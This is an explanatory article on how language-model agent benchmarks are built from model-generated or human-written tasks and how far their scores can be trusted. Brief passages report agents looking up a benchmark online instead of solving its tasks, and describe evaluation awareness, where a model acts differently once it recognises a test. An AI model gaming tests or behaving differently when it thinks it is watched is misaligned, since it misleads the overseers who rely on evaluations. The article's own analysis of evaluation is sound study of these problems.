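# Synthetic and human-written tasks in the evaluation of language-model agents

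## What an agent benchmark consists of and why models are used to write its tasks

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools over several steps, for example to run commands in a shell, navigate a website, or change records in a company's database. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring how well such agents work. Each task consists of an instruction, an environment to act in, and a way to decide whether the agent succeeded. The benchmark's score is usually the share of tasks the agent completes successfully.

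Agent benchmarks have more parts that can go wrong than older tests of AI systems. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, contrast them with multiple-choice tests, which are marked by comparing a label with an answer key. An agent produces edited files, altered records or free text, so designers have to build both the setting and the means of judging the result. The settings have also grown. Rogge (2026), in *Evaluating agents entirely on the Hub*, describes tasks that each contain a whole project, in which the model makes tens or hundreds of tool calls and a second language model may judge the result.

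Designers increasingly use other language models to do some or all of this construction. How far to trust a score on the resulting tasks, and whether to trust a score on human-written tasks more, depends on which parts the models produced and what the score is used for.

### The parts of one task

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) contains customer-service tasks for a fictional online shop and airline. In one shop task, the customer is Mei Davis, who is in debt, sad and says very little. She wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy permits only one return or one exchange per delivered order, so she cannot do both. She then wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to be told both amounts.

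The agent knows none of this at the start. A second language model, the simulated user, receives the text about Mei Davis as its instruction and plays her in conversation, and the agent has to get the details from her. (In benchmarks without a conversation, the instruction goes straight to the agent.) The environment consists of a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, fifteen tools for reading and changing it, and a written policy. The reference solution, which the benchmark treats as the correct result, is a single change to the database, the return of the water bottle. Afterwards a program, the checker, passes the agent only if the database is identical to the one that the reference solution produces and the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64, the savings from the return and from the exchange.

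Checking the database is useful because an agent can announce a booking that it never made. Microsoft's ThinkingBox also grades agents on the records they leave behind, as Kundu (2026) explains in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this method can miss policy violations. An agent that issues the return without first asking the customer to confirm breaks the policy but still passes.

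Each of these parts can come from several places. A person can write it. Designers can collect it from work that people did for other reasons: SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, takes its tasks from problem reports on public software projects and runs the projects' tests on the agent's repair. A program can fill in a template, as Barres and Dong (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, did when they assembled telephone-support tasks from small units. Or a language model can generate it. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, had models write most of a harder extension of τ²-Bench, called τᶜ-Bench. Set beside the Mei Davis task, it shows how mixed the origins can be:

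| Part | Mei Davis task (τ-bench) | Task in τᶜ-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | People wrote it and revised it after trial runs | A model wrote it to fit a given sequence of tools |
| Tools and policy | People designed them | Carried over from τ²-Bench |
| Database records | GPT-4 wrote code that produced them; people fixed the bugs | A model wrote the records the task needs |
| Reference solution | People annotated it, sometimes by editing an agent's own actions | A statistical model proposed the tools, a language model judged whether the sequence was plausible and filled in the details |
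| Checker | A program compares end states and looks for figures in the replies | A program compares end states |
| Simulated user | GPT-4 | A language model |

If a synthetic task is one whose instruction, data, solution or grading came wholly or partly from a language model, then both columns describe synthetic tasks. The label alone therefore gives little information about how a task was made. In τ-bench, a person decided what Mei Davis wants and what would count as helping her, while models made most of those decisions in τᶜ-Bench.

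### Why designers generate tasks

The most common reason for using models to write tasks is the amount of work involved in writing them by hand. Keren and colleagues list what an author must do for one task of this kind: write the instruction, configure the environment, work out the correct tool calls, and verify that the end state is consistent and that an agent can reach it. *Better Harness*, the software company LangChain's account of its own practice, describes hand-written examples as often valuable but hard to produce in quantity. Anthropic's developer documentation suggests that anyone who needs hundreds of test cases have its model Claude write more from a starting set, and it ranks volume above quality. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has a commercial interest in this advice. By contrast, Yao and colleagues slowly annotated 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, then ran them many times.

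Some designers have no usable real data. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) notes that records of an agent's real work often contain emails or travel details that privacy rules protect, or are too few for thorough testing, especially before launch. Synthetic tasks let a team test an agent before it has users. This reason for using them weakens once the agent is in service. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which teams with a live product can find in their bug tracker and support queue.

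Real data can also be too ordinary. Wang and colleagues observe that records from a controlled setting may contain few outliers, so practitioners add artificial ones. Keren and colleagues raise a related problem with human-written tasks. Human authors usually start from a story and then derive the tool calls it requires, so the benchmark includes only the tool combinations that occurred to them. Keren and colleagues' method starts from a varied sample of tool sequences and then creates stories that fit them. It produced more than twice as many distinct tool combinations as τ²-Bench.

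Generation also lets designers control difficulty. Barres and Dong say their task generator ensures "domain coverage and controlled complexity". Keren and colleagues make a finished task harder by having the simulated user speak more vaguely and cooperate less, and by planting decoys in the database, such as a fully booked flight on the route the customer wants. Coverage and control over difficulty are reasons to use any kind of automatic construction, and Barres and Dong got both from an ordinary program. A language model can also write a plausible story around each combination.

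Benchmarks also need new tasks as agents improve. A benchmark is saturated when the best agents solve nearly every solvable task, so it no longer separates them. Anthropic reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 30% to above 80% within a year, and warns that near saturation, large gains in ability appear as small gains in score. Keren and colleagues present generated tasks as a renewable supply. Gemini-3-Flash scored between 0.82 and 0.94 on τ²-Bench, but between 0.28 and 0.61 on their tasks. A generator can also replace tasks whose answers have leaked faster than human authors could.

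Not everyone agrees that these pressures justify having models write the tasks. Steunebrink (2026) argues in *How to Create a Benchmark* that experts in the relevant trade should write them or at least specify them.

### Validity, realism and contamination

A task has task validity if an agent can solve it if, and only if, the agent has the ability the task is meant to test. Zhu and colleagues, who proposed this criterion for agent benchmarks, found that some of τ-bench's airline tasks do not meet it. In these tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. An agent that only sends empty replies also leaves the database unchanged. Without any knowledge of ticketing rules, it passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

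Outcome validity means that the checker's verdict matches whether the agent succeeded. ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* gives an example from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. An agent was asked how long a route would take and answered "45 + 8 minutes". The checker passed this answer, although the correct one was 63 minutes. Checkers can also reject good solutions. In one τ²-Bench task, according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the reference solution, and the checker recorded a failure.

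Realism is how closely the tasks, users and environments resemble those the agent will meet in use. Keren and colleagues say that the first versions of their generated tasks lack it because they spell out every step, whereas real customers are ambiguous, change what they ask for and sometimes act in bad faith. The later rounds of added difficulty are partly an attempt to fix this. Human authorship does not remove the problem, because tasks are easier to check when they have a single correct end state, which real customers' requests may not have. Yao and colleagues kept rewriting their instructions until each one allowed only one such state, running every shop task more than 40 times to look for ambiguities.

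Contamination occurs when a model is exposed to a benchmark's tasks or their solutions during training, so that its score partly reflects recall. The τ-bench code is public, so a model that had seen the Mei Davis task in training could produce 54.04 and 41.64 without calculating them, and its pass would look the same as one earned by solving the task. A similar leak can happen during the test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025) reports that agents searched for the benchmark on a public data-sharing site instead of solving the task. Newly generated tasks guard against both problems as long as they stay private.

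### Order and level

To judge whether synthetic tasks can stand in for human-written ones, researchers often run the same models on both and ask whether the two tests put the models in the same order. The usual measure of this rank agreement is Spearman's correlation. It is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. When there are no ties,

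ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Take four models with invented scores:

| Model | Human-written test | Rank | Synthetic test | Rank | d² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 1 | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| B | 85% | 2 | 55% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 60% | 3 | 30% | 3 | 0 |
| D | 45% | 4 | 25% | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The two tests disagree about which model is best, which may be all a buyer wants to know, even though 0.8 sounds like strong agreement. ρ would also have been 0.8 if C and D had changed places instead. With so few models, a high ρ can easily arise by chance. Four of the 24 possible orders of four models give 0.8 or more, so two unrelated tests would reach it one time in six. With ten models, a single swap of neighbours leaves ρ at about 0.99, which chance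 would almost never produce.

In the table, the average score falls from 70% on the human-written test to 40% on the synthetic one. Spearman's formula uses only ranks, so a test that is harder for every model can lower all the scores without changing their order. Wang and colleagues therefore report both the Spearman correlation and the absolute gap in success rates, averaged over the agents, when they compare a synthetic dataset with a real one. For the invented scores in the table, that gap would be 30 points.

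Good agreement on both counts does not show that either test measures the right thing. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of commonsense tests, points out that a cleaned-up benchmark can correlate highly with its original just because the cleaning preserved each model's relative advantages. A heavily rewritten benchmark can rank models differently because it measures a different mix of abilities. Telling these cases apart requires comparing both versions with an outside result. An outside result is also needed when the reference is a human-written test with faults of its own.

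### What a score is used for

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) draws on a view from measurement theory that validity belongs to the interpretation or use of a score, not to the test itself. On this view, a researcher first states the inference that the score should support, then the conditions under which each step of that inference holds. The same set of synthetic tasks can therefore be good enough for one purpose and useless for another.

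Of the uses of a benchmark, comparing models depends least on accurate absolute scores. If every score is 30 points too low, the benchmark may still identify the better of two models. For comparison, its rankings need to agree with those of a trusted reference, across enough models and among models that perform similarly. There also needs to be some assurance that the test does not favour the model that generated it.

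A benchmark can find faults without ranking agents correctly or containing a typical mix of tasks. If a strange request leads an agent to refund the wrong customer, it has exposed a real fault, even if customers rarely make that request. Someone has to read the record of the run to confirm that the agent made a mistake and that the checker did not reject a valid solution. Artificial outliers are well suited to finding faults this way. If an agent passes every task, that shows only that these tasks exposed no faults.

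Estimating success in deployment is much more demanding, because the success rate itself has to be right. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls this property predictive criterion validity, meaning that the score predicts performance in real use. It depends heavily on the mix of tasks. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, while the chance that it solved a task eight times out of eight was about 25%. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, the chance of eight successes would have been about 2%. The failures must therefore cluster in particular tasks, and the success rate in a real shop would depend on how often customers make difficult requests. A synthetic set with the wrong proportion of difficult requests will misestimate that rate even if each task is flawless.

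Evidence about what a test measures does not automatically support a forecast. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) separates the finding that task scores reflect some reasoning ability from the finding that this ability predicts an outcome outside the test in a specified population. A deployment estimate based on that ability needs both findings. Anthropic treats monitoring of the live system as the ground truth for an agent's performance, and warns that automated tests can create false confidence when they do not match real usage.

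Predicting behaviour means estimating what a model will tend to do, such as whether it asks customers to confirm before it moves their money. A checker that looks only at the final database would miss this, so the evidence has to include what the agent does along the way. The evidence also has to show that the model acts the same outside the test. A model that recognises an artificial customer might ask that customer for confirmation but not ask a real one. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and a more accurate checker would not correct for it.

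## How synthetic agent tasks are built and what their designers checked

Designers used language models to write test questions before using them to write tasks for agents. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues used language models to produce 154 sets of short test items, many of them yes-or-no questions. Crowd workers rated the items as highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the answer labels, in some cases more often than with the labels of comparable human-written sets.

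A rater can judge some test items just by reading them. For an agent task, the rater must also know whether the tools work, whether the records mentioned in the instruction exist, and whether there is a second solution that the checker would or wouldn't accept. Benchmark builders therefore combine human review with automatic checks, though the balance between the two varies widely.

### Requests invented for real tools

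Qin, Liang and colleagues (*ToolLLM*, 2023) built ToolBench, a large collection of tool-use requests for training and testing agents. They started with 53,190 real APIs (interfaces through which one program requests data or actions from another) from RapidAPI, an online marketplace. They dropped the ones that failed, responded slowly or returned junk such as error pages, which left 16,464.

A program selects a few interfaces, and ChatGPT writes requests that need them. Some requests use a single tool, which may offer several interfaces. For the others, the program picks two to five tools from the same category or collection, because tools drawn at random from the whole marketplace are rarely related. ChatGPT receives the interfaces' documentation, three sample requests written by experts, and instructions to write ten new requests. Each request must use at least two interfaces without naming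 them, be at least thirty words long, and include made-up details such as street names and companies.

Like the method of Keren and colleagues, this method starts with the tools and then fits a story to them, which makes the stories less plausible. The prompt gives ChatGPT an example of how to combine basketball news, cat facts and hotel search, in which someone wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe, needs cat facts and NBA news for inspiration, and is looking for a hotel in Houston for the cat's party. The request uses all three tools, but it seems very unlikely that anyone has ever made it.

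The automatic filter on the requests is minimal. It removes a request if ChatGPT listed an interface outside the sample, and nearly 200,000 requests passed. It does not remove requests that the tools cannot fulfil or that contain an invalid email address.

ChatGPT also looked for the solutions. It worked through each request with the live interfaces, and when it got stuck it could go back and try a different action. Qin and colleagues kept the successful runs, 126,486 pairs of request and solution, as training data for their own model. The test requests have no reference solution because the interfaces' answers change over time and a request can have many correct solutions. Instead, ChatGPT judges each of the agent's runs at least four times, and the majority verdict decides whether it passes. The ToolBench pass rate counts fulfilled requests, but also runs where the agent gave up because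 the request was unsolvable or because it had tried all the tools and none returned anything useful.

Human annotators agreed with ChatGPT's pass-or-fail verdicts 87.1% of the time, and with its choice of the better of two solutions 80.3%. That is enough agreement to tell a strong method from a very weak one. But with about one verdict in eight in dispute, the verdicts are little help in judging a gap of a few points, especially if the errors favour one kind of agent. The agreement figures also cover only the judging, although ChatGPT had written and solved the requests as well. The collection has nonetheless lasted, and *ToolOmni* (2026) describes it as an ideal testbed for an agent's generalisation and reasoning.

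### Human rules around generated data

People made most of the decisions in τ-bench, the source of the Mei Davis task, and used models to produce the data. Yao and colleagues based the tools and policies on those of real shops and airlines but simplified them to keep the parts consistent. The customers' instructions took the most work.

The instructions needed so much rewriting because it is easy to leave out a detail that affects the outcome. If the text does not say how the customer wants to pay, the simulated customer may choose a gift card in one run and a credit card in the next, and the database then ends up different although the agent did nothing wrong. After a trial run with an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo, the writer added any missing preferences, so much of the detail in these customers' stories is there to make the checking reliable.

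The designers also used repeated runs to decide which tasks to check for faults, since a task that an agent almost never solves may be broken. Separately, Yao and colleagues read all 40 failures from one GPT-4o run on the 115 shop tasks. They traced four of the failures to a typo or an ambiguity in the instruction and corrected those tasks.

Both procedures look for faults where agents fail, so they miss faulty tasks that agents pass, such as the airline tasks that an agent can pass by sending empty replies. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that tuning the instructions with one model's runs introduces a bias, because wording that works for GPT-4 Turbo may be unclear to another model. Careful human work also missed some faults; according to *MAD-OPD* (2026), a recent release of τ²-Bench includes more than 75 fixes to the airline and shop tasks.

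The basic arrangement of simulated customer, written policy and working tools has spread, and *T1-Bench* (2026) applies it to a range of other services.

### Tasks composed from units with known solutions

Barres and Dong automated the step that had taken τ-bench's designers so much effort. For their telephone-support tasks, models drafted the databases, the tools, the tests for the code and a description of the business, and people corrected the code until it passed. The simulated customer has a mock phone whose settings only the customer can change, so the agent has to talk the customer through the repair.

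Each small unit of a task consists of three kinds of function. An initialisation function creates a problem, a solution function repairs it, and an assertion function tests whether the phone now works. In one task, the customer is John Smith, whose phone has shown "No Service" for hours. The initialisation functions have switched on airplane mode and dislodged the SIM card. The solution is to switch airplane mode off and reseat the card, and the assertion function checks that the phone has a connection. If he only switches airplane mode off, the phone still has no signal and the assertion fails.

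To build a task, the program takes at most one unit from each group of mutually exclusive or alternative problems and joins the units' functions. It runs the initialisation functions, then the solution functions, and confirms that every assertion holds at the end. It also confirms that the task counts as unsolved until the last solution function has run. Barres and Dong obtained 2,285 tasks from 15 groups this way and kept 114.

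This proves that the task has a solution with no unnecessary steps, which is a much stronger guarantee than a reader's opinion. The checker for these tasks tests only the final state of the phone and service, so an agent that gets the phone working another way also passes.

The procedure cannot show whether customers have such problems. Barres and Dong chose the 114 tasks to balance the types of complaint and the number of faults, so 42 of them involve five or more faults at once, and six involve nine. Phone companies presumably get few such calls. Models wrote the agent's manual from the finished tasks and their solutions, and people then refined it. A company's manual, however, exists before the customer calls and may omit the customer's problem. A score on these tasks shows how well an agent follows a manual that covers the faults it encounters.

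### Easy steps chained into a hard instruction

*AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used models for almost the whole process of building tasks. The agent works on a simulated Ubuntu desktop, using a mouse and keyboard to operate a browser, office programs and other ordinary software. The method relies on the fact that it is easier to carry out a series of small steps, each starting from where the last one ended, than to work out the whole series from a description of the result.

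The process begins with a persona, a one-line description of a computer user. GPT-4.1 receives the persona and a screenshot of the desktop, then proposes a simple first task. In one published example, the persona is a senior student at Kentucky Wesleyan College, and the task is to search for the college's 2024 academic calendar in Chrome. An agent then attempts the task in at most ten steps. GPT-4.1 chooses each action, and a second model works out where on the screen to click.

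A separate verifier model extracts the task's requirements, selects the relevant screenshots and decides whether the agent succeeded. If the agent completed only part of the task, another model rewrites the task to describe what the agent accomplished. GPT-4.1 then proposes a follow-up task that builds on the current state of the desktop. It is also told which earlier proposals failed, so that it can suggest something simpler.

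In the student's case, the agent completed five follow-ups. It found the commencement date, opened the Calendar application, scrolled back through the months, created an event with a note, and added a reminder. Finally, a model merges the first *n* steps into one instruction, which becomes the task at difficulty level *n*. The table shows what each level added for this student and the average length of tasks at that level across the benchmark.

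| Level | What the student's instruction adds | Average steps | Average number of applications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Search for the 2024 academic calendar | 5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | Find and report the date and time of commencement | 12 | 1.7 |
| 3 | Open the Calendar application to view or record the date | 23 | 2.3 |
| 4 | Scroll back from March 2025 to June 2024 | 34 | 2.8 |
| 5 | Create an event called "Graduation Day" with a note about the gown and arriving an hour early | 41 | 3.1 |
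| 6 | Set a reminder for the day before | 45 | 3.3 |

The final instruction tells the agent to find the commencement date in the college's online calendar, create the event with its note, and set the reminder, but it doesn't give the date. The generating agent had already found the date and had the right application open when it created the event. The tested agent starts from the beginning and has to plan the whole sequence.

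Xie and colleagues tested four models from early 2025 on 50 tasks per level. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini, solved 18% at level 1 and 4% at levels 5 and 6. GPT-4.1 solved nothing beyond level 3, and at levels 4 and 6 only o4-mini and Claude 3.7 solved anything, around 4%. People solved 70% of a sample of 20 level-6 tasks, so most of the hardest tasks can be done. With 50 tasks, 4% is two successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The models nearly always failed at the upper levels, and the results there are too imprecise to rank them.

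A chain of six steps costs about $0.60 in model fees and yields six tasks, or $0.10 each, so the benchmark's more than 6,000 tasks would cost roughly $600. Xie and colleagues put the human labour at 4.4 hours per task for OSWorld, the human-written benchmark whose simulated desktop they use, and at about 17 hours for TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work. Their figure for τ-bench, two hours, is a guess based on three minutes of reading for each of 40 trial runs. The $0.10 figure somewhat overstates the savings, because the six tasks from one chain overlap heavily. An agent that cannot find the college's calendar will fail all six of the student's tasks, so they provide much less information than six independent tasks would.

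Human annotators reviewed 100 randomly sampled tasks, about 16 from each level, along with their recorded runs. They judged 91% feasible and realistic, 90% coherent from one step to the next, and 94% relevant to the persona. They agreed with the verifier's verdict on 88%. Two evaluators' judgements of the verifier had a kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Model drafts and human selection

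*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that tests whether agents with control of a computer carry out harmful instructions. Some tasks adapt publicly documented security incidents. For the rest, models proposed 50 scenarios and then 20 variants of each, or about 1,000 candidates. People did most of the selection, and reviewed and revised the candidates for realism.

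A contributor who had not worked on the task then rated its suitability from 1 to 5, and the 104 highest-rated tasks from both sources went into the benchmark. The team drafted the grading rules partly from models' suggestions, had an uninvolved contributor review them, and ran several models on each task to check whether the verdicts were right. The work took four contributors about one hour per task.

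That is far more attention than an AgentSynth task gets, and much of it goes to the grading rules, which a casual reader would not examine. Most of the candidate tasks never reach the benchmark. The selection still depends on a rater's idea of a good test item, so a dull but common kind of misuse could be passed over for a vivid but rare one. Tian and colleagues call the finished tasks "expert-written", although models drafted some of them. They also say that prompting alone gets tasks of limited quality and diversity from current models, which suggests that human revision and selection improved the tasks.

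### What a plausible task leaves open

Reviewers of generated items tend to reward clarity, but clear items can be poor tests. In *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items* (2024), annotators rated questions about short texts and gave GPT-4's questions the top rating 84 times out of 180, considerably more often than the human-written ones. GPT-4's questions were easy to answer from the text, but they were also easy to guess without it, which makes a question nearly useless as a test of reading. The raters apparently cared more about the first property than the second.

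AgentSynth's reviewers had a similarly limited brief. For "feasibility and realism", they had to judge whether a real person could plausibly complete the task with standard software. A person could complete the student's task, but the ceremony took place on May 3, 2024, and the calendar seems to have opened in March 2025, so the student would be setting a reminder for a graduation that happened ten months earlier. The level-4 instruction also has the agent scroll back to June 2024, the month after the ceremony, "in preparation" for adding the date. My best explanation is that the generating agent happened to stop there and the later models treated that stopping point as a goal.

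Choices made earlier in the process also limit what the tasks can contain, and reviewers of the finished tasks do not see what was left out. AgentSynth excludes any step that its own agents could not complete within ten actions. It also excludes anything that needs a login or sends an email, which Xie and colleagues acknowledge rules out much office work. *YourBench* (2025) compared models as writers of test questions and found that o3-mini's were among the most valid but covered a narrow range and were often routine or algorithmic. A review of each question on its own could miss this lack of variety.

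To find out why a task is hard, designers have to change something and measure the effect on the score. Yao and colleagues took the written policy away from the agents. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33% to 11% on the airline tasks, so following the rules mattered there, but it fell only from 61% to 57% on the shop tasks. Common sense and the tools seem to have been enough for most of the shop tasks that GPT-4o solved, even though the Mei Davis task looks like a test of whether the agent knows the rule about one return or one exchange.

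Tian and colleagues ran a similar check by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet harmless versions of their tasks with the same structure and difficulty. Its refusal rate fell from 31% to zero and its success rate rose from 60% to 83%, so refusals had lowered its original score more than inability had.

AgentSynth's difficulty is harder to interpret. It is designed to make tasks hard by chaining easy steps, yet o4-mini failed 82% of the level-1 tasks, which have no chain. According to the verifier, the agent that generated these tasks had completed each of them. That agent used a separate model to decide where to point the mouse, and the tested models did not. Xie and colleagues list inaccurate clicks as a frequent cause of failure, so much of the low score may reflect poor mouse control rather than poor planning. They also applied the method to web pages converted to text, where the agent picks numbered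 elements instead of pointing a mouse. There GPT-4.1 solved 12.9% of the merged tasks and o4-mini 6.5%, the reverse of their order on the desktop. The gap is small enough to be chance, but the reversal is consistent with mouse control having affected the desktop scores.

Correct grading is a separate matter again, and here AgentSynth's designers went beyond asking for opinions. They took successful runs and altered the result slightly, for instance by saving a file under an almost correct name. The verifier wrongly accepted 12% of these near misses. It correctly accepted 94% of runs with irrelevant changes, such as a resized window. If *p* is an agent's true success rate, *s* the share of successes that the verifier accepts and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly accepts, then

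measured score = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

An agent that never succeeds would score *f*. Because the measured scores at the top levels were 4% or lower, the verifier must catch ordinary failures more reliably than near misses. But even if *f* were only 2%, with *s* at 94%, a measured score of 4% would mean a true success rate of about 2%. This error may grow as agents improve, because a better agent's failures are more likely to be near misses.

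Some designers have replaced the human reviewers with models. *SPM-Bench* (2026), a synthetic set of questions about microscopy, had four models from different companies rate the same 200 questions. Average ratings for overall quality ranged from 3.84 out of 5 (GPT-5.5) to 4.74 (Qwen 3.6 Max). The designers took these high ratings as strong evidence of near-expert quality. But the models rated identical questions, so a spread that wide means that a good part of the rating depends on which model gives it. The ratings also don't show whether the questions separate people who understand microscopy from people who do not.

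## Direct comparisons of synthetic tests with human-written or reference data

Researchers can learn more about whether a synthetic test can replace a human-written one by running the same models on both than by asking reviewers how good the questions look. They have mostly made this comparison with short questions about a text, because human-written tests of that kind already exist and their answers are easy to mark. Comparisons involving agents are rarer, and the most detailed one uses records of finished tasks rather than live environments.

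### Two reading tests rebuilt by a model

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests, DROP and CondaQA, following the original guidelines. People wrote the original questions about Wikipedia passages. DROP's questions require counting, comparison or arithmetic, while CondaQA's concern what follows from a negative statement in the passage.

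Both tests also contain edited items, which make lucky guesses less useful. In one CondaQA passage, a man loses nearly all his possessions except a guitar and a car. One edit adds the guitar to the possessions he lost, which changes the answer to a question about whether he can still play it. A second kind of edit rewords the negation, and a third removes it. A model gets credit for a "full bundle" only if it answers the question correctly for the original passage and all three edits. In DROP, some edits add a reasoning step to the question.

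For each promising prompt, one of the researchers read 16 generated items and counted how many met the guidelines. The rounds of prompting for the questions went like this:

| Round | Change for CondaQA | Valid | Change for DROP | Valid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Crowd workers' instructions for question and edits | 18.7% | Crowd workers' instructions | 62.5% |
| 2 | Crowd workers' instructions for the question only | 25.0% | New prompt | 25.0% |
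| 3 | New prompt | 37.5% | Generate eight questions, drop simple ones | 31.3% |
| 4 | Generate eight questions, drop those that miss the negation, ask about stated facts or lack a proper answer | 68.7% | Also drop double questions and wrong answer types | 43.8% |
| 5 | Also drop questions that restate the negation | 81.2% | Add examples of nine kinds of reasoning | 75.0% |
| 6 | Add examples of kinds of reasoning | 37.5% | Also drop questions that need outside knowledge | 100% |
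| Larger sample | Prompt from round 5 | 72.8% | Prompt from round 6 | 88.7% |

Instructions written for people made poor prompts. Much of the improvement came from generating more questions than needed and having the model discard the bad ones. Examples of different kinds of reasoning helped a great deal with DROP but cut validity by more than half for CondaQA, so there was no general recipe. The final figures are lower than the best ones from the small samples, as expected when a prompt is chosen for its results on 16 items.

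The validity of the edits varied more. In the final samples, 98.2% of the edits that removed a negation were valid, compared with 65.0% of those that added a reasoning step to a DROP question.

Gill and colleagues asked 16 language-technology researchers to compare generated and human-written items in random order. The researchers judged 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, against 58.1% of the human-written ones. For DROP, the figures were 81.2% and 78.1%. The whole study had only 63 pairs of questions, so these differences amount to two questions for CondaQA and one for DROP. The generated questions looked about as good as the human-written ones, but the differences are too small to call them better.

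Direct preferences were similarly close. For CondaQA questions, the researchers preferred the generated version in 35.5% of comparisons and the human-written version in 32.3%. When the comparison is limited to pairs whose generated question both the researcher and one of the study's authors considered valid, those figures become 53.3% and 20.0%, but this filter removes only poor generated questions, not poor human-written ones. For the edits that add a reasoning step, the researchers preferred the human versions, 34.4% to 18.8%.

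Five models were then tested on both versions. DROP scores measure word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and CondaQA scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated | Full bundles, human-written | Full bundles, generated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 76.7 | 79.7 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
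| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 69.8 | 84.1 | 37.2 | 47.7 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 72.4 | 83.1 | 41.9 | 52.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 51.2 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 | 76.3 | 39.5 | 38.6 |

Every model scored higher on the generated DROP questions than on the human-written ones, by 21 points on average. The gap was about as large for the other models as for GPT-4 Turbo, so self-bias does not explain it. On CondaQA, accuracy was only 7 points higher on the generated questions on average, and Llama scored almost the same on both sets.

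### How a valid question can be easy

According to a CondaQA passage, the southern pole star, Sigma Octantis, is more than one degree from the pole and barely visible on a clear night. The human-written question was whether inexperienced sailors could easily use it on a cloudless night to find their direction to within one compass degree. To answer, a reader has to notice both the star's faintness and its distance from the pole. The generated question was whether navigators could rely on the star under cloudy skies or in light-polluted areas. This question concerns an implication of the star's faintness, but a reader can answer it without the passage, since no star is reliable under cloudy skies.

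In a DROP passage about an American football game, the human-written question asks how many more yards the last touchdown was than the first. The reader has to put the touchdowns in order, find two distances and subtract. The generated question asks how many touchdowns Kevin Smith scored. DROP accepts counting as a kind of reasoning, but the passage describes Smith's last touchdown as "his second of the game", so the reader can answer without counting.

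Guidelines usually cover what a question must be about and what it must avoid, but give much less detail on how many facts a reader must combine. A reviewer who checks a question against them therefore has no reason to mark it down for being simple. Gill and colleagues suggest that human writers interpreted the rules more loosely and added flourishes, which looked like small flaws next to the tidier generated questions but also made the human-written ones harder. CondaQA's human-written questions averaged 27 words, compared with 18 for the generated ones.

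Breaking question production into small steps, with a filter after each one, raised validity. Gill and colleagues leave open whether it also lowered difficulty. It plausibly did, because a model that filters questions may reject those whose reasoning it cannot follow.

### How much of the gap comes from authorship

The 21-point gap on DROP overstates how much easier the generated questions are than human-written ones. Gill and colleagues used only human-written questions for which earlier researchers had also written a version with an added reasoning step, and these were unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on them but 83.1 on a sample of 1,000 questions from the original test, only slightly below its 84.8 on the generated questions.

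DROP's original writers also had a direct reason to make their questions hard, because they had to produce questions that an existing reading system could not answer. Gill and colleagues left that requirement out for the generated version because of doubts about how natural such questions are.

The two versions also went through different checks. Three people answered each generated question, and Gill and colleagues kept only the questions on which at least two agreed. They describe no such filter for the human-written items, which came with their original answers. Their counts imply that at least 68 generated DROP pairs (a question and its edited version) were checked, and that both questions passed in 50. People tend to disagree about ambiguous or difficult questions, and models are likely to do badly on both kinds.

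The three-person check used to filter the generated questions could account for the whole gap between the models' scores on human-written and generated questions in CondaQA, but not in DROP. People answered 91.9% of the original CondaQA questions correctly. As a rough calculation, make the extreme assumption that the check would have removed the other 8% from the human-written sample and that the models had failed every one of them. The models' average accuracy on that sample would then rise from 74% to about 81%, which is their average on the generated questions. On DROP, where people score 96.4, the same calculation raises the models' average only from 61 to 63, compared with 82 on the generated version. Putting the human-written questions through the same check would show how much of each gap it explains.

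The evidence for a change in model order is also limited. The five models rank in the same order on both versions of DROP. On CondaQA, GPT-4o ranked last on the human-written questions and first on the generated ones, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is −0.3. However, that comparison used only 59 generated questions, so fewer than five questions separate the best model from the worst.

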